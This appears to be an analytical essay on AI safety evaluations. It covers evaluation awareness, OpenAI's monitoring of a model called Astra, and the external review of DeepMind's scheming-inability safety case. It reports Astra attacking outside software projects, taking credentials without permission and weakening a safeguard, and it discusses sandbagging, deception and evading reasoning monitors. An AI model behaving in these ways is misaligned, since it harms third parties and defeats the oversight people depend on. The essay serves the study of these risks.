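Evaluation awareness can make a model's measured rate of misbehaviour much lower than its rate in real use. Suppose a model misbehaves only when it hasn't noticed a test, and it notices the test in half of the samples and says so each time. Its rate in real use would be double the measured rate. If it noticed the test in 99% of samples but mentioned it in only half, its rate in real use would be 100 times the measured rate. Evaluators would see the same transcripts in both cases. There is no evidence that Astra behaves this way, but the measured rate alone can't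 rule it out.

In 2024, evaluators tested GPT-4o's self-knowledge because a lack of it might show that the model couldn't scheme, whereas signs that Astra understands its situation are a reason to trust its good behaviour less. OpenAI looks for "oversight gaming", in which a model reasons about how it will be graded or monitored and acts on that reasoning in a way that undermines the test. OpenAI likens results affected by reasoning about grading to results from a test the model had already seen in training.

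The same problem makes bad behaviour harder to interpret. The UK AI Security Institute gave Astra simulated hacking challenges in which internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra attacked open-source software projects outside its task, for example by trying to get malicious code accepted. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500. Astra often considered whether the environment was simulated, and sometimes correctly spotted inaccuracies in it.

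If Astra attacked only because it had correctly worked out that its environment was simulated, the result would be much weaker evidence of what it would do outside a test. But the institute points out that in earlier security incidents, models from other developers had wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before acting outside their task, so a model that attacks because it believes it is in a simulation could do real harm if it is mistaken.

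### How OpenAI deals with tests that look like tests

OpenAI addresses this problem best with its simulation of coding work, because the tasks come from real use. The researchers took past tasks from OpenAI staff, cut each conversation off at a certain point, and had each model produce the next turn. Another model simulated the responses from tools such as file systems. A monitor then rated each model's actions on a severity scale from 0 to 4.

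Astra mentioned being in an evaluation in 9.6% of these tasks, far less often than in Apollo Research's tests but more often than Sol did (2.8%). When OpenAI compared only the tasks in which neither model mentioned being evaluated, Astra still had about 57% fewer flags at level 3 than Sol. OpenAI also asked a model to pick the real transcript from pairs of real and simulated ones. The model wrongly picked Astra's simulated transcript 42.6% of the time, where 50% would mean that it couldn't tell them apart.

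This is considerably better evidence of how Astra behaves at work than a rate from an obvious test. The evidence still depends on what Astra mentions, and most of the tasks are ordinary coding, where a model with hidden goals might gain nothing by misbehaving. The serious flags included cases where Astra extracted a service's secret credential without permission and weakened a safeguard on releasing software. OpenAI attributes such behaviour mainly to eagerness to finish a task, which is a different danger from scheming.

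To catch what the tests miss, OpenAI monitors all of Astra's work with tools, including in public use, and the monitor can read Astra's written reasoning. But that reasoning contained less incriminating information than earlier models' reasoning did, and Astra could underperform on tests when told to without being detected by monitors designed to catch this. OpenAI had already seen signs of the problem in GPT-5.2. In some tests, that model wrote that it should not use a hint in the prompt, but the hint still made it more likely to choose a wrong answer.

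One claim about what Astra can't do remains important to this part of the argument. OpenAI's tests indicate that Astra can't hide the reasoning it needs for a difficult task inside ordinary text about something else. If this is right, Astra could evade a monitor of its written reasoning mainly when it can do the task without writing its reasoning down. An inability to hide reasoning is easier to test than an inability to scheme, because evaluators can tell the model to hide its reasoning and see whether it succeeds.

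But this protection is shrinking. Astra can do many more tasks without written reasoning than earlier models could, and the UK AI Security Institute's results suggest that the length of such tasks may have grown about tenfold. The test results are also valid only if Astra wasn't sandbagging when it failed to hide its reasoning, which OpenAI would need evidence from outside these tests to show.

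## Google DeepMind's inability argument and its external review

Google DeepMind has published the most explicit argument for inferring a model's inability from failed tests. Phuong and colleagues made it in May 2025 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Google later ran the same tests on Gemini 3 Pro. Each of the eleven situational-awareness tests is a task, not a quiz, and the model can finish it only by working out something about its situation and acting on it. Tests like these would solve the problem with self-knowledge quizzes if the only problem were that answering differs from acting.

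### Two abilities, at least one missing

According to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, the argument runs as follows:

1. To cause severe harm by scheming, a misaligned model needs both basic situational awareness and top human-level stealth.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these.
3. Gemini 2.5 Pro therefore cannot cause severe harm by scheming.

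Stealth here means the ability to get around oversight without being caught. DeepMind was mainly concerned about harm inside an AI company, where a model could sabotage code, research or decisions.

DeepMind's headline claim, that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned", is broader than this argument because it isn't limited to scheming. Barrett and colleagues understand that DeepMind chose the broad wording on purpose, because it expected oversight to prevent severe harm whether or not the model was scheming. But the evidence is about scheming, so they recommend narrowing the claim or adding arguments that cover misalignment without scheming.

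DeepMind has to show only that the model lacks either situational awareness or stealth, so its argument is stronger than one based on situational awareness alone. Suppose the model fails both sets of tests, but an evaluator still thinks there is a 20% chance that it has enough situational awareness and a 20% chance that it has enough stealth. If the two sets of tests could be wrong only for unrelated reasons, the chance that the model has both abilities is 4%. If one cause, such as sandbagging, could explain both failures, the chance could be as high as 20%.

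Barrett and colleagues would prefer DeepMind to show that a model lacks both situational awareness and stealth, because they doubt that harm requires both. A model that understood its situation but could not act stealthily might persuade staff to relax their oversight, or do harm openly with their approval.

DeepMind set the required level of stealth by comparison with human employees. It reasoned that ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging or taking over the company, so a model under similar oversight would need similar skill. The reviewers found no worked threat models or case studies to support this reasoning and regarded it as an intuitive analogy.

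They offer two counterexamples. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows systems and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In 2012, a faulty software release at Knight Capital, a trading firm, led to losses of over $460 million within 45 minutes. Nobody had to hide anything in either case. (DeepMind's paper doesn't define severe harm. The reviewers put the threshold at over $1 billion in losses, over 100 deaths or thousands of casualties from one incident, so the Knight Capital loss falls short of their own definition.)

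Both incidents were accidents. Unlike a careless engineer, someone who wanted to cause damage repeatedly would have to stay hidden, but a model might need only one damaging change. Because the argument compares the model with employees, it also depends on people watching the model as closely as they watch each other.

### Tests that require action

In a challenge called Max Tokens, the agent's settings severely limit how much text it can write at a time, but its task requires longer outputs. The agent can succeed only by noticing the limit and raising it. Barrett and colleagues found that in nine of the eleven challenges, including this one, the agent has to realise that it can't finish without changing a configuration file. In the other two, it has to repair a broken tool or get information from logs.

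A quiz question about the limit would give away the difficult part, which is realising that a setting is causing the problem. In the challenge, the agent must also apply what it finds to itself and change the right file. The challenge therefore largely answers two objections to quizzes, that a model may know facts it can't use and that an agent may learn during a task what it didn't know beforehand.

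But testing actions instead of answers mainly helps an evaluator interpret a pass. An agent that raises its own limit has used a fact about its situation, and memorised facts about language models wouldn't explain that. A failure is harder to interpret, because the agent may have missed the limit, edited the file badly, given up early or decided that it shouldn't change its own settings.

Suppose agents able to act on their situation pass such a challenge only half the time because of these other obstacles, while agents without the ability pass 5% of the time. If the evaluator starts from a 20% chance that a model has the ability, a pass raises that chance to 71%, but a fail lowers it only to about 12%. These figures are invented, but they show why action tests may not help an inability argument much, since it relies entirely on fails.

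### Gemini 3 Pro's results

In November 2025, Google reported that Gemini 3 Pro had solved three of the eleven situational-awareness challenges and one of four stealth challenges. (Elsewhere, the report gives the number of stealth challenges as five.) The model performed much like the Gemini 2.5 models, with notable gains on two of the situational-awareness challenges, though in many cases it scored lower than Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google concluded that the model had not reached the relevant capability level, but did not say how many challenges a model would have to solve to reach it.

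Google took precautions that make the failures more credible. The software running the agent prompted it to reason and reflect, and Google ran 50 attempts. Google also checked samples of transcripts for spurious failures, such as those caused by errors in the test environment or problems with tool calls. The tests used a similar earlier version of the model, and Google expected the final version to perform about as well.

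Even so, the results don't fit a simple claim that the model lacks the ability. Gemini 3 Pro solved three of the eleven challenges, and only two of the eleven don't depend on changing a configuration file. The model could therefore find and remove a restriction in its own settings in at least one case. Its failures on the other challenges suggest that it couldn't do so reliably, but a model with thousands of opportunities to cause harm might need to succeed only occasionally.

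Whether a model has "solved" a challenge also depends on the pass rate the evaluator requires. If the threshold is success in most attempts, a model that succeeds in 10 out of 50 fails, even though it has shown that it can do the task. Barrett and colleagues object that DeepMind set the pass rate in its original tests arbitrarily, and DeepMind itself described its thresholds as "somewhat arbitrary".

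Outside testers found that Gemini 3 Pro had a substantial propensity for strategic deception in certain limited circumstances. Google's experts accepted that this could affect users in rare situations, but they considered severe harm very unlikely because the model was "insufficiently capable of stealth and situational awareness".

At the time, Google called its approach to these abilities exploratory and did not tie the test results to explicit criteria for accepting risk. The tests therefore had no formal role in deciding whether the risk was acceptable, yet Google cited them as its reason for discounting evidence of deception. If the tests are only weak evidence of inability, Google should have given the evidence of deception more weight.

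Google had more direct evidence about one kind of harm, the sabotage of AI research inside a company. Outside testers found Gemini 3 Pro better at this than earlier Gemini models, but inconsistent at complex, multi-step sabotage. They concluded that it was unlikely to be capable of causing catastrophic harm this way on its own, and Google's experts agreed. This conclusion is easier to defend than one based on the situational-awareness tests, because it doesn't depend on the premise that sabotage requires situational awareness.

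### The reviewers' verdict

Six people carried out the external review, published in April 2026. Each worked on it about one day a week for three months, or roughly four person-months in total. They examined the original safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro, not the later results for Gemini 3 Pro. They had little contact with DeepMind, which clarified its main claim before they started and could comment on a draft near the end.

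Two of the reviewers graded how strongly the evidence supported each of the claims that DeepMind based on its tests.

| Claim | Situational awareness | Stealth |
|---|---|---|
| The tests capture the ability that matters | Weak support | Moderate support |
| The model does badly on the tests | Moderate support | Moderate support |
| The model lacks the ability | Weak support | Weak support |

For situational awareness, the grade of "weak" means that Barrett and colleagues judged the failures only slightly more likely if the model lacked the awareness that matters in deployment than if it had it. It doesn't mean they thought the claim was probably false. The evidence was better for a narrower claim, that the model doesn't reliably find and remove restrictions of the kind in these tests.

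The external review gave the situational-awareness tests a lower grade than the stealth tests for how well they capture the ability. DeepMind says situational awareness includes knowing facts about language models and their deployment, using those facts to reach a goal, and seeking new information. The tests mainly cover one use of such facts, removing a restriction. DeepMind also didn't define the "basic" level of awareness that a model would need, so outsiders couldn't check whether the tests covered it.

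Nine of the eleven challenges follow one pattern, so the reviewers count about three distinct tests. The setting was also narrow, since the agent worked mainly on a Linux computer in a single session.

An evaluator can write hundreds of quiz questions about different aspects of a model's situation, but has to build a working environment for each agent challenge. Evaluators will therefore be tempted to build many challenges from a few ideas. Agent challenges can be more realistic than a quiz but cover less of what the model might know.

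The reviewers also doubt that behavioural tests could ever be enough on their own. They point out that in other industries, builders of systems that could cause severe harm typically have to show a failure probability of around one in a billion. If a system never fails in n independent trials, a tester can be 95% confident only that its failure rate is below about 3/n. Showing a rate below one in a billion this way would take about three billion trials without a failure.

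No AI developer could meet that standard with agent tests, so it would be unfair to single out DeepMind for missing it. This limitation is a reason to want other evidence as well, such as records of how well reviewers and monitors catch problems in practice.

### Noticing a restriction and leaving it alone

Another of the reviewers' objections applies to any test that scores only what an agent does. An agent that leaves its settings unchanged may not have noticed the restriction, or it may have noticed and decided not to remove it. The test counts both as failures, so an evaluator can't tell from the score which one happened.

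Google published what looks like an example. In the challenge with a faulty tool, Gemini 3 Pro considered whether to accept its calculator's output or try to fix the calculator. It noted that it had been told to use the tool, but not to give answers that were correct by standard mathematics. It then reasoned that sticking with a strange tool is usually best in such environments, because a later check might depend on the tool's output.

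Google doesn't say how that attempt ended. An agent that followed this reasoning would fail the challenge, and its failure would count as evidence that it lacked situational awareness. Yet it would have noticed the fault, thought of the repair and guessed how someone might check its work.

Google found several transcripts in which Gemini 3 Pro was clearly aware that it was a language model in a synthetic environment. In an easier version of Max Tokens, where the prompt told it to edit its settings, it wrote that this was probably a test of its ability to modify its own constraints. Google also looked for sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, and found no examples, which is somewhat reassuring. But an agent that leaves a faulty tool alone because it wrongly thinks the evaluator requires this isn't sandbagging, since it is trying to do well.

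An agent might also hold back because it was trained to respect restrictions. OpenAI counted attempts to get round an access restriction as misbehaviour when it tested GPT-6 Astra, but an agent can pass Max Tokens only by removing a restriction. As developers train agents to be more careful with settings and permissions, scores on challenges like Max Tokens could fall even as the agents understand their situation better. This might partly explain why Gemini 3 Pro often scored lower than Gemini 2.5 Pro, though there is no direct evidence for it.

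DeepMind could correctly reply that a model can't do harm with awareness it never acts on. But an agent that notices a restriction and leaves it alone is showing restraint, which is evidence about its tendencies. The inability argument was appealing because it was meant to hold even for a misaligned model. If some of the failures came from restraint, the argument works only if a misaligned model would show the same restraint when it had something to gain.

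A few extra runs would help separate these explanations. If agents passed much more often after the evaluator told them they could change any setting, restraint probably caused many of the earlier failures. If they still failed when told exactly which setting to change, they probably lacked skill with files and tools.

After an agent fails, the evaluator could also ask it what limited its output. A correct answer would show that the agent had noticed the limit or could at least identify it when asked. A quiz question could therefore reveal awareness that the action test had missed. Barrett and colleagues criticise DeepMind for not trying to bring out hidden abilities or examine the model's internal states.

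### What DeepMind acknowledged

Phuong and colleagues had already listed many of the weaknesses in their argument. Barrett and colleagues credit them with noting that:

- sandbagging, evaluation awareness or later improvements in agent software could mean that a model is more capable than its results suggest;
- the tests may be too hard or too specific for failures to mean much elsewhere;
- the results from people, which serve as a comparison for the stealth tests, are few and noisy;
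- a model may need less stealth than a person if it acts faster, has more opportunities or has superhuman skill in an area such as coding; and
- companies may oversee AI less closely than they oversee staff, because it produces so much work or because oversight costs money.

DeepMind considered these points important but still expected the argument to hold in the near future. The reviewers object that DeepMind neither estimated the remaining risks nor explained why they were acceptable. Readers who know about the weaknesses therefore have little basis for deciding how much less to trust the conclusion.

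The reviewers also call the evaluations thoughtful and DeepMind's decision to release them publicly commendable. They find the safety case unusually explicit about its structure, its reliance on tests and some of the ways it could fail. They think the gaps they identified reflect the state of the field and aren't unique to DeepMind.

How much the gaps matter depends on the purpose of the safety case. The reviewers judged it by the standards for a deployment decision, but they couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used it for one or meant it as exploratory research. As research, it is more useful than a short verdict in a system card because others can examine each step and say which ones they doubt.

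DeepMind also limited the argument to immediate successors within four months. It published the argument in May 2025, so the period had ended before Google reported on Gemini 3 Pro in November, and Google needed new test results. Gemini 3.1 Pro followed in February 2026. The *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (Google DeepMind, 2026) describes it as the next iteration in the Gemini 3 series and, at the time, Google's most advanced model for complex tasks. At that pace, a finding of inability that applies for four months covers only about one further release.

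The argument is also likely to stop holding, because it depends on models lacking abilities that developers are working to build. An agent is more useful to customers if it can work out why it is stuck and fix the cause. Creative planning and an understanding of what people believe make it more useful too, and Barrett and colleagues point out that such skills also contribute to stealth and deception.

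### Google's capability levels

Google uses its Frontier Safety Framework to identify models whose abilities could pose severe risks and to decide what safeguards they need. Version 3.0, from September 2025, describes two levels of "instrumental reasoning", roughly the ability to work out which steps would serve a goal. At the lower level, a model would have enough situational awareness and stealth that, without further safeguards, Google couldn't rule out the model significantly undermining human control. At the higher level, Google couldn't rule this out even if it monitored the model's outputs, including its written reasoning.

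In version 3.1, from April 2026, Google replaced these two levels with a single level, "Stealth and Situational Awareness". A model reaches it if it can use details of its deployment and get around basic oversight well enough that, without additional safeguards, Google "cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control". The definition is almost the same as that of the lower level in version 3.0, but Google now uses the level differently in its decisions.

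| | Version 3.0 | Version 3.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Type of level | Critical, but exploratory and for illustration only | Tracked, which is below critical |
| Harm that the type of level is meant to capture | Severe | Significant but not severe |
| Rules for accepting the risk | None specific to these levels | Rules for models below the level and for models that reach it |
| Response when a model reaches the level | Possible automated monitoring of its reasoning in high-stakes internal uses | Regular risk assessments, with more safeguards if the risk from internal use is unacceptable |

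Google's framework counts a model that reaches none of its levels as an acceptable risk, so failed tests can now affect which assessments the framework requires. If Google concludes from failed tests that a model is below the Stealth and Situational Awareness level, the framework doesn't require the further assessment of the model's tendencies and safeguards that it would require if the model reached that level.

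Read literally, "cannot rule out" is a demanding standard. The tests that Barrett and colleagues reviewed only weakly support inability, so they arguably would not be enough by themselves to place a model below the level. Google can also draw on other evidence and expert judgement. It said in its Gemini 3 Pro report that its decisions about critical levels include a safety margin for the limits of its tests and threat models.

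Google can still deploy a model that reaches this level if safeguards reduce the risk of significant harm to an acceptable level, or if it judges that the model is "very unlikely to possess the propensities" that would create a material risk of such harm through misalignment. These conditions apply to external deployment and to high-risk internal uses, such as automating AI research. Google must also consider its security adequate. It reserves safety cases for models that reach critical levels, so it doesn't require one at this level.

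Arguing from tendencies is a sensible option because it reduces the pressure to claim that a plainly capable model can't do something. But Google can use this argument only once a model reaches the level, and such a model may well recognise when its tendencies are being tested. Apollo Research discounted the low rates of misbehaviour it found in GPT-6 Astra because of this problem.
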